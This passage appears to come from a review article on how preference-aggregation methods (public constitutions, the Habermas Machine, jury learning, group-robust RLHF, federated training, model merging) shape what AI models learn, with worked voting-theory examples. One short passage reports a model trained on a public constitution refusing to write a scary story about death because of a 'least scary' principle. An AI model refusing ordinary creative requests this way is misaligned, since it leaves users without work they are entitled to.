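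They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and one written by Anthropic. The two constitutions share about half of their concepts. The public one puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The models performed almost identically on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this only just statistically significant. (Their table labels the score "harmfulness",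 but the text treats higher numbers as better.)

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. It matched the opinions of American political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, two to three percentage points less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think the match was weaker because the model declined to give an opinion more often, which the principles about impartiality would encourage.

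These results show that the constitution affected the model, but they don't show that the model follows what the public voted for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of adherence, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. The experiment also didn't compare merging rules. Changing about half of the concepts had small effects on most of the tests, so replacing a few statements near the cut-off would probably have had even smaller effects. The exceptions would be prompts to which one principle directly applies. For example, the public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles is to choose the response that is "least scary", while the other model told the story.

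### The Habermas Machine

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on one another's statements but never tried to reach a joint position. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses language models to help small groups reach one. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement.

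*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for turning individual opinions into a group statement. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule turns the predicted rankings into a shortlist, the members rank the shortlisted statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner. Members then write critiques, the system drafts revised statements, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

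The voting rule is the Schulze method, which always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majority votes, each only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose three of seven people rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The chain from A through B to C has five votes behind each link, while C's direct win over A has only four, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, so A wins.

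The Schulze method violates reinforcement because it is Condorcet-consistent. It also isn't decomposable, since with two options it is ordinary majority voting. Neither failure affected the experiments, because each group received its own statement and nobody merged the groups. They would matter if someone used the system for a whole country by having thousands of small groups deliberate and then combining their statements. Testing for either property would first require all the groups to rank the same statements, because each group's candidate statements come from its own members' opinions.

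The system works in two stages, but it divides the statements into batches and does not divide the people. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it drafts 16 statements, keeps the one that wins on predicted rankings, and repeats this until it has four for the members to rank. If the predictions are right and one of the 64 drafts would beat every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner), that draft wins its batch and then the final, so the batching does no harm. If there is no Condorcet winner, the result can depend on which drafts share a batch.

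In the experiments, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred them. Groups were also less divided after deliberating. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

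The voting rule alone wouldn't give the minority this influence. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins, whatever the other two think. The minority's influence must come largely from the drafting, because a statement offered to the majority can also include the minority's concerns. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that a system of this kind should guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation. Proportional weight on average across an experiment doesn't guarantee them influence in each one.

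Tessler and colleagues also explain why they chose a voting rule over a sum of scores. A 2022 version of the system tried formulas that ranged from treating everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member, much like the α rule. Such formulas assume that strength of preference can be compared between people, and they give people a reason to exaggerate. Rankings don't need that assumption, and they reduce the incentive to exaggerate.

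The Habermas Machine produces statements for people, but its training also used feedback from groups. Participants' rankings trained the model that predicts preferences, and the statements they rated highly trained the model that drafts statements. The first model predicts each person's preferences separately, which preserves disagreement that a single reward model would average away. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts this with systems that ask people to vote directly and look for statements that bridge opposing groups.

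A later design, *Habermolt* (2026), gives each participant an AI agent. The agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation, write candidate statements when an important position seems to be missing, and rank the whole pool of statements. The Schulze method again picks the winner, and the system recounts whenever a user edits their agent's contribution. Because every agent ranks the same pool in a single vote, the result is necessarily the direct one, provided the agents represent their users accurately.

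### Juries with assigned seats

Polis derives its groups from how participants vote. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and co-authors introduced in 2022, the designer decides in advance which groups sit on a panel and how many seats each receives. They built the method to classify content, for example to detect toxic comments. A model learns to predict how individual annotators would label an item, and the system fills the seats with annotators who fit the designer's description. It then outputs the jury's predicted verdict, so no new people need to vote.

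A group's share of the jury seats determines its weight in the jury's average. Suppose a comment mocks a minority that makes up 10 per cent of annotators. Members of the minority rate the comment's harmfulness at 8 out of 10, and everyone else rates it at 2. The average of all annotators is 2.6. If the designer gives the minority six of the twelve seats, the jury's average is 5.

Whether the jury passes the two tests depends on how it reaches its verdict. If it averages its members' ratings, the verdict is a weighted mean of the group means, which passes both tests as long as the direct average weights each annotator as the seats imply. A majority vote isn't decomposable, and a small change in the jury's composition can reverse it. In the example, giving the minority seven seats instead of five raises the average only from 4.5 to 5.5, but reverses a majority vote on whether to remove the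 comment.

Jury learning's main advantage over a clustering method is that it departs from the direct result openly. Anyone who thinks six seats are too many can say so, whereas few people could tell from a Polis map how much influence a participant in each cluster has. The drawback is that the designer chooses both the groups and their weights, with no vote on either.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

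Gordon is also a core contributor to a project that doesn't divide its participants into groups. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

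OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time on average. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The overall rate of agreement is a mean, so averaging the groups' rates, weighted by group size, gives it exactly. But it can hide a group that the document serves badly. If four fifths of participants agreed 90 per cent of the time and the rest 40 per cent, the average would also be 80 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides, and leaves them to future research.

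The rankings didn't train a model directly. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the text, and OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. It considered issues that a participant judging one prompt couldn't see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a mass scale. Such checks are reasonable for a company to make, but they mean that no fixed rule connects the rankings with the outcome. OpenAI could decline a change that every country in the survey favoured, so reinforcement applies to the survey results but not to the decision.

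A follow-up project asked participants for reasons as well as rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts from the same survey, with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own.

A response's score is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes

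(mean rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4).

The fourth root gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. Participants never saw the criteria others wrote, so each participant-written criterion has only one rater. A participant who gives their own criterion a 10 adds 10 to the total, as much as 16 people who give a criterion an average of 5. The score also isn't decomposable. If two groups of 16 each give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 10 in each group but 11.9 when the groups merge. The average of the two groups' contributions is 10 and their sum is 20, so neither gives the merged figure.

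Hitzig and colleagues present the score as one possible way to use the data. They tested it on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores agreed more often with the crowd's combined ranking, matching its order for 75 per cent of pairs. The researchers built that ranking by averaging each response's position across all the participants' rankings, which is Borda's method and so satisfies reinforcement.

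### Principles that conflict

When people vote on principles one at a time, they can approve a set that nobody could follow. Suppose three equal groups vote on three statements.

| | An AI should always be honest about a user's work | An AI should never upset a user | Honesty about a user's work sometimes upsets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Group 2 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
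| Group 3 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Majority | Agree | Agree | Agree |

Each group's opinions are consistent. Group 3, for example, believes that honesty and kindness never conflict. But the three majority opinions contradict one another because a different set of people makes up each majority.

A high threshold makes this less likely. If k statements can't all be true, a consistent person agrees with at most k − 1 of them, so the average agreement across the statements is at most (k − 1)/k in any group. With two groups, at least one statement must then have a Polis score no higher than ((k − 1)/k)². This limit is 0.69 for six statements, below the cut-off of 0.723 in Collective Constitutional AI, and 0.73 for seven. So if everyone is consistent and votes on every statement, the constitution can't contain a contradiction that needs six or fewer statements. Participants voted on only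 a small share of the statements, which weakens the guarantee. The process did exclude two opposed statements, one putting the common good before individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither had enough support across both groups.

Most conflicts between principles are of another kind, which no threshold can prevent. The public constitution favours responses that are "as helpful to the user as possible", "most creative" and "least scary". People can sincerely agree with all three, because they conflict only on certain requests, such as one for a horror story. The votes show that participants value each principle, but not which should take priority when they conflict. The votes could be the same whether 90 per cent of participants wanted the model to tell the story or 90 per cent wanted it to refuse.

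Votes on principles thus lose information, much as groups do when they report only a winner. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left the trade-offs to the model, and they write that such choices need much more human input. Rankings of responses, as in OpenAI's survey, show which answer people prefer when principles conflict, but only for the prompts in the survey. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each case without weighing the wider trade-offs.

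Hitzig and colleagues removed conflicting criteria in a smaller version of their dataset, which they released alongside the full one. It has up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They chose these for their high ratings, with help from a language model and human reviewers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full list was to add relevant Islamic context, and another was to avoid religious or moral commentary. The short list leaves out both, but it includes a criterion to mention the effects on gender equality, which some participants wanted and others would have considered beside the point. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short lists often reflect the dominant views in their sample.

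OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction in the Model Spec's system has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A user can generally override the default against abuse by asking for a harsh joke at their own expense, but no user can override the rules against helping to build a bomb. OpenAI assigns these levels itself, and its 2025 report said that public input was less likely to change higher-level rules. Participants therefore have the least influence over the rules that prevail in a conflict.

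## What have training experiments with groups found?

None of the experiments below isolates the effect of merging judgments within groups of people before training. A clean test would train two models on the same human judgments, one on all the judgments pooled together and the other on summaries that each group had made first. With everything else held fixed, any difference between the models would come from the merging. Most of the experiments instead compare rules for merging group results, or compare a pooled model with separate group models that are never merged.

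### Training for the worst-served group

Two methods from 2024 changed the goal of training from serving people well on average to serving the worst-off group as well as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, by Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors, fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups g of E_π[r_g],

where E_π[r_g] is the average score that group g's reward model gives to the policy's responses. At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest score and updates the policy to raise it.

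Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO), by Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and co-authors, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method computes each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with higher losses as training goes on. (The abbreviation GRPO also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm whose "groups" are sets of answers to one prompt.)

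*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and GRPO both improve results for the worst-served group, but need everyone's data in one place and concentrate each update on a single group. The criticism that they neglect the other groups applies more to MaxMin-RLHF, because GRPO shifts weight between groups gradually.

If every group scores policy A above policy B, taking the minimum across groups preserves that ranking, because the group that is worst off under A scores B even lower. But the result can depend heavily on the choice of groups, as it did when the same four annotators could be grouped by country or by religion. Comparing either method with ordinary training also can't isolate the effect of merging, because ordinary training has a different goal.

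### Countries as groups

In a 2025 study, Srewa and colleagues compared four merging rules, treating each country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys as one group. The data cover 2,554 multiple-choice questions and record what share of each country's respondents chose each option. Given a question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, Google's small language model Gemma-2-2b-it either predicted the share of people choosing each option or ranked the options by popularity. The prompt asked about "a typical group" without naming a country, so the model had to give one answer for all countries.

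The study is federated, which means each group keeps its data and sends only results to a central server. The groups were countries, and each scored the model's output with a small predictor that estimated how its people would answer. The server merged these scores into one reward and updated the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Three of the rules take the average, the minimum or the maximum of the countries' scores. The fourth, an adaptive rule, gives more weight to countries that the model has matched poorly in the past, but switches to the plain average when the current scores are nearly equal. Srewa and colleagues measure how equal the scores are with a fairness index, 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. If two countries score 0.9 and 0.6, the index is 0.96. If both score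 0.3, it is 1, so a perfect index can mean that the model matches every country equally badly.

In the ranking task with four options, the model earns 4 points for ranking the right option first, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last, and the points are divided by 10. Random guessing averages 0.25. Srewa and colleagues call this a Borda reward, but it differs from the Borda score defined earlier. These are the results when the same measure was also used as the reward.

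| Merging rule | Fairness index | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

In Srewa and colleagues' table, the worst-served country scored slightly higher under the plain average than under the adaptive rule, and lowest under the minimum rule, which is meant to protect it. They write that the adaptive rule does best for that country, with a score of 0.61, but in the table 0.61 is the average over countries.

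The rules' results barely differed when the model predicted shares. With one reward, based on the distance between predicted and actual shares, the worst-served country had an error of 0.06 under three rules and 0.07 under the maximum. The adaptive rule probably had little chance to differ from the plain average, because it switches to that average once the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the index on this measure ended at 0.99.

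Another problem is that two of the paper's reward formulas, as written, give a lower number for a better match, so a rule that takes the minimum would select the best-served country. The follow-up study avoids this by subtracting the distance from 1.

### The follow-up study

In APPA, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold for switching to the plain average from 0.9 to 0.99 to keep the adaptive rule active for most of training. They also smoothed each group's record, keeping 80 per cent of the old value at each step and adding 20 per cent of the new score. The weights respond strongly to differences in these records. For example, two groups with records of 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

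The study used the same Pew data and a second dataset, OpinionQA, whose groups are parts of the American population, such as Protestants, conservatives and people without a high school diploma. It trained three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, under the average, minimum and adaptive rules. For the Pew data, each cell below gives the average score over countries, then the score for the worst-served country.

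| Model and task | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, predicting shares | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama, predicting shares | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen, predicting shares | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Gemma, ranking options | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, ranking options | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
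| Qwen, ranking options | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

The adaptive rule scores highest in every row. Its largest lead over averaging for the worst-served country is 28 per cent, when Gemma ranks options. But before any of this training, Gemma already scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. An initial stage of training, before any merging, lowered this to 0.329. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.359 under averaging and 0.461 under the adaptive rule, so most of the adaptive rule's lead comes from regaining what the initial stage lost.

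Results on the American data are less uniform. The adaptive rule again did best for Gemma and Llama when they predicted shares, but for Qwen the minimum rule had the higher average (0.823 versus 0.780). The minimum rule also did slightly better for the worst-served group when Llama and Qwen ranked options.

Some of the results should be read with caution. Qwen trained with averaging did slightly worse at predicting shares in the Pew data than the model it started from, which scored 0.730. This looks more like a failed training run than an effect of averaging. Gemma's fairness index on the same task is also exactly 0.0300 lower under averaging than under the minimum rule on all three measures of fit, which is odd and needs an explanation. The tables don't give margins of error.

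The minimum rule doesn't produce the highest minimum, possibly because it works question by question, whereas the reported score averages over questions before taking the minimum. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for France and 0.4 for Japan on one question, and the reverse on another, while a second model scores 0.6 for both countries on both questions. The minimum rule ranks the second model higher because its lowest score on each question is 0.6, rather than 0.4. But the first model has the higher reported score, because each country averages 0.65. The adaptive rule follows each country's average over time, which is closer to what the study measures.

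### What a pooled comparison would have shown

Neither federated study includes a model trained in the same way on pooled opinions for comparison. The closest substitutes are the starting models. In 2025 Srewa and colleagues first trained Gemma to imitate population-averaged preferences, and in APPA they used the most common answer across all groups. Reinforcement learning then continued from these models, so the improvement over them reflects both the extra training and the merging rule.

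Pooling answers across groups could have trained the model towards a different prediction. Suppose a question has two options and three groups of equal size, in which 80, 60 and 10 per cent of people answer yes. The pooled share is 50 per cent, so a model rewarded for matching it should predict 50. Under the average rule, the model is instead scored on how far its prediction is from each group's own share. A prediction of 50 misses the three groups by 30, 10 and 40 points, a total of 80. A prediction of 60 misses by 20, 0 and 50, a total of 70, and no other prediction does better. The average rule therefore trains the model towards the median group's share. This applies to the Wasserstein distance, the main reward for predicting shares in OpinionQA.

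The OpinionQA groups also overlap. A white Republican man in the South belongs to at least four of them and influences the reward through each one. Anyone comparing the merged result with one computed directly from individuals would first have to decide how much each person should count.

### When federated training equals pooled training

Federated systems often combine model updates rather than rewards. In federated averaging, each group receives a copy of the current model, trains it on its own data and returns it. The server averages the copies and starts another round. Srewa and colleagues used this method to train the predictor that stands in for each group's opinions.

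Under the right conditions, federated averaging gives exactly the same model as pooled training. Let group k have n_k of the n comparisons, and let L_k be its average loss. The pooled loss is the size-weighted average of the groups' losses, and so is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the model's parameters θ against the gradient with a step size η. If each group takes one step from the same starting point,

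Σ (n_k/n) · (θ − η∇L_k(θ)) = θ − η · Σ (n_k/n) · ∇L_k(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ).

The size-weighted average of the groups' copies equals the result of a single step on the pooled data. This holds in every round, so the two methods always produce the same model. The results would differ if groups of unequal size were given equal weights, or if each group ran an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient before taking the step. The server can avoid the optimiser problem by merging the raw gradients first and applying the optimiser to the result.

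If each group takes several steps before merging, only its first step starts from the shared model. Later steps start from a copy that the group's own data have already changed, so the copies drift apart. The three equal groups from earlier prefer response A to B with probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20. Pooling their data gives A a score 0.15 below B's, but averaging three fully trained reward models, one per group, gives A a score 0.61 above B's.

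Increasing the number of local steps in federated averaging can change the model's preferred response from B to A. Suppose each step changes a group's score gap by the difference between its actual and predicted preference for A. With one local step per round, training settles at −0.15, the pooled result. B stays ahead with up to 16 steps, but A is ahead with 17 or more, and the gap approaches 0.61 as the number of steps becomes very large. Engineers usually increase the number of local steps to reduce communication, so in this example that choice would also determine which response the model prefers.

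Both federated studies merge rewards when they train the language model. This doesn't cause the same drift, because the server makes every update. The result can still differ from the pooled one, depending on what each group scores and how the server combines the scores.

### Mixing data or merging models

Drift is greatest when separate models are trained to the end before their parameters are averaged. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with training one model on mixed data. Their groups are objectives, not people. They sorted ten preference datasets by whether the labels concern helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination of these, and used DPO to train a separate model for each of five categories. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo supplied most of the labels.

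The table gives the average relative improvement in the three qualities over the starting model, in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, proportions set by rules of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixed data, filtered to reduce conflict | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain average of the models' parameters | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| TSVM merging | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM merging | 14.97 | 3.36 |

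TSVM breaks each model's changes into their main directions and reduces the overlap between models before adding the changes together. RESM, Yang and colleagues' own refinement, also filters out changes that look like noise. Both methods did better than the best data mixture on both models. Plain parameter averaging did worse than the best mixture on both models, and on Mistral it also did worse than the simple mixture.

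Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing, but much of its advantage on Llama comes from harmlessness. The merging method RESM improved harmlessness by 35 per cent and helpfulness by only 1.4 per cent, while the best mixture improved helpfulness by 2.7 per cent. The choice of merging method also mattered at least as much as the choice between merging and mixing.

The results show that developers can get quite different models from the same data by merging at a different stage. They don't show how merging would treat real disagreements, because helpfulness and honesty can improve together, but two groups who want opposite answers to the same prompt can't both get them. Averaging parameters is the same as averaging scores only in a linear reward model.

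### One reward model or several

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group favoured concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

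Gopinadh and colleagues first trained a single reward model on all the comparisons, and it predicted 46.9 per cent of choices correctly. They then sorted the raters into three clusters by which responses they preferred and trained one reward model per cluster, which raised accuracy to 67.9 per cent. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the pooled model's poor result to a majority that dominates two minorities. But all three groups have 20 raters, so group size can't explain why the model worked better for one of them. The pooled model scored 46.9 per cent, slightly worse than a coin toss. With a quarter of the raters held back for testing, the test set would contain about 240 comparisons, few enough that random guessing would often score that low. The reward models were simple logistic regressions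 that didn't receive length as a separate input, although the groups differed mainly in the length they preferred. A stronger pooled model might have found a compromise, such as favouring medium-length answers.

A simulation like this can't show how often or how strongly real groups conflict, because the researchers decide how the simulated raters disagree. Real people may also care about length on some prompts and not on others, or change their minds. Within those limits, the study shows that separate models can capture tastes that a single model misses. It doesn't test two-stage aggregation, because nobody merged the three models into one or used them to train a policy.

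In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for each preference group, then combine them by training a final model to reproduce the score gaps that each group's model gives on that group's comparisons. On the DSP dataset, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on all the data predicted 78.8 per cent of the majority's choices but only 31.5 per cent of the minority's, so it usually gave the higher score to the option the minority had rejected. PAFO raised the minority's figure to 74.5 per cent and left the majority's almost unchanged at 78.7 per cent.

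Most of that gain doesn't require separate group models, since another baseline that only reweights the training data reached 72.7 per cent for the minority and 76.4 for the majority. The final PAFO model also receives each user's identity and history, so it can score the same response differently for different users, which avoids much of the problem of combining conflicting preferences into one score.

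### A comparison on human labels

The closest test on human judgments concerns hate speech, and it combines the judgments of individuals instead of groups. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. They trained classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. One classifier learned directly from the share of workers who chose each label. Another had a shared core with a separate output for each of 106 workers, and it averaged the predicted probabilities from these outputs at the end.

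| | Trained on pooled shares | Average of 106 workers' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Posts with unanimous labels | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Posts with disagreement | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 46.2% | 24.5% |

The two approaches agree with the majority label almost equally often overall, but they differ sharply on the disputed offensive posts. In principle, averaging probabilities across people should reproduce the pooled shares, but only if every worker has labelled every post. Here only three workers labelled each post, so the model is mostly averaging predictions of how people who never saw the post would have labelled it. It also leaves out workers with fewer than 50 posts in the training data.

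The test counts a prediction as correct if it matches the majority of the three workers who labelled the post. If those three were unusually strict, a model that correctly predicted the view of all 106 would be marked wrong. The low score on disputed posts therefore doesn't show that merging individual predictions represents people less well. When the averaged model was wrong on posts that divided workers between "hateful" and "offensive", its confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the model trained on pooled shares. But Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging the outputs can obscure minority views that the individual outputs capture.

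### Who the annotators are

Changing the annotators can change the result even if the merging rule stays the same. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors, records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries about model responses. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that such preferences are subjective and depend on context. The paper also cites a 2026 study of pluralistic values by Ali and co-authors, which found that a trained model's behaviour can change with its annotators' demographics, the rating scale, the training method and the handling of disagreement.

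Chua and colleagues ran a study in Malaysia without training a model. Twenty participants, three per prompt, judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses had majority support, so recording only the winner would discard an answer most of the panel accepted. One set of responses came first on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

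Chua and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of prompts had two or more responses with majority support, and they connect this to Malaysia's cultural, religious and regional diversity. However, participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and independent random judgments at that rate would have produced almost exactly the same result. The finding shows how much is left out when a label records only the winning response, but it isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints.

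Annotators can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A difference between two small groups may therefore be partly noise, and having people rate the same exchange more than once would help to show how much.

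The same paper tests how the choice of annotators affects majority labels, using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators into halves by how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The less variable half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority label flipped on 17 prompts when panels came only from the less variable half, and on 11 when they came only from the more variable half.

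Filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly flips 18.6 per cent of labels. However, PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be only about 11 per cent. Adding the other count, 11, gives 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the reported figure may combine the two counts.

These groups aren't demographic, and age, politics, religion and other traits explained little of the variation between annotators. It is also unclear which half gives the better labels. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts about self-harm will give ratings that vary a lot within that theme, while one who reacts only to the topic will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

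## What does a mismatch say about the values a model has learned?

Suppose direct aggregation ranks response B above response A, but two-stage aggregation of the same judgments ranks A above B. The ranking the model learns then depends on how the annotators are grouped as well as on what they prefer. Calling it "what people prefer" is incomplete, because the same people in different groups could have produced the opposite ranking.

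The two routes can disagree even when opinion isn't close. Among 81 annotators, a response needs 41 votes to win a direct majority. Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, point out that 25 votes can be enough if the same people vote in nine groups of nine, because five votes win a group and five groups win overall. A response that 56 people oppose can therefore win. They prove that this minimum is lowest when the number of groups equals the number of members in each group. As the electorate grows, the minimum approaches a quarter of the votes.

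A mismatch can also reverse a preference that every group shares. This happened in two earlier examples, one where groups compared different pairs and pooling the data reversed their rankings, and one where the reward model couldn't score responses freely. A developer who checked each group separately would have found only support for A, but would still have trained a model to favour B.

New data can also overturn the current verdict even when they support it. Suppose a developer chooses the response with the higher median rating, then hires two more annotators to confirm the choice.

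| | Ratings of A | Median of A | Ratings of B | Median of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three annotators | 1, 4, 4 | 4 | 3, 3, 9 | 3 |
| Two new annotators | 10, 10 | 10 | 9, 9 | 9 |
| All five | 1, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 4 | 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

Both new annotators rate A above B, but adding their ratings makes B win. Voting theorists call this a no-show paradox, because the two would have helped A more by not taking part. Scoring rules and ordinary means avoid it, because each person who puts A above B can only add to A's lead. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing a single winner can produce the paradox when there are four or more options and enough voters. In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of an election law because of a related effect, in which a party could lose seats by gaining votes.

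### How optimisation enlarges a small difference

The nine annotators have already shown that the last stage of training can turn a small mismatch in the data into a large difference in behaviour. The formula behind that example follows from what this stage maximises. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, it looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's responses. The best policy is

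π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)) / β. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. For any two responses, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp(β(r(A) − r(B))).

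Now suppose that A wins 51 per cent of comparisons with B by one route and 49 per cent by the other. The fitted score gap is +0.04 in the first case and −0.04 in the second. If the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the trained model gives A this often:

| β | A wins 51% of comparisons | A wins 49% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

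At β = 50, a difference of two percentage points in the labels becomes a difference of 76 points in behaviour. These figures describe the optimum. A real training run may stop well short of it but moves in the same direction, and users who see only the trained model can't tell whether annotators were nearly evenly split or strongly agreed.

### Three roles for annotators

Whether a mismatch is an error depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

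Under extension, annotators try to judge each case as the designers would. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants for annotation work who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Under evidence, annotators know or reveal something that the designers don't. Anthropic's researchers took this approach in 2022 when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Under authority, annotators have some right to decide, whether or not they know more than others. Coyne puts jury learning in this category because its designers ask whose views should determine the verdict.

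If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the right answer is whatever the designers would have chosen. The designers can label a sample of the disputed cases and keep the route that better matches their labels, or overrule both. Disagreement between groups suggests that at least one group has misunderstood the instructions, and Coyne sees little reason to give groups special weights when annotators have this role.

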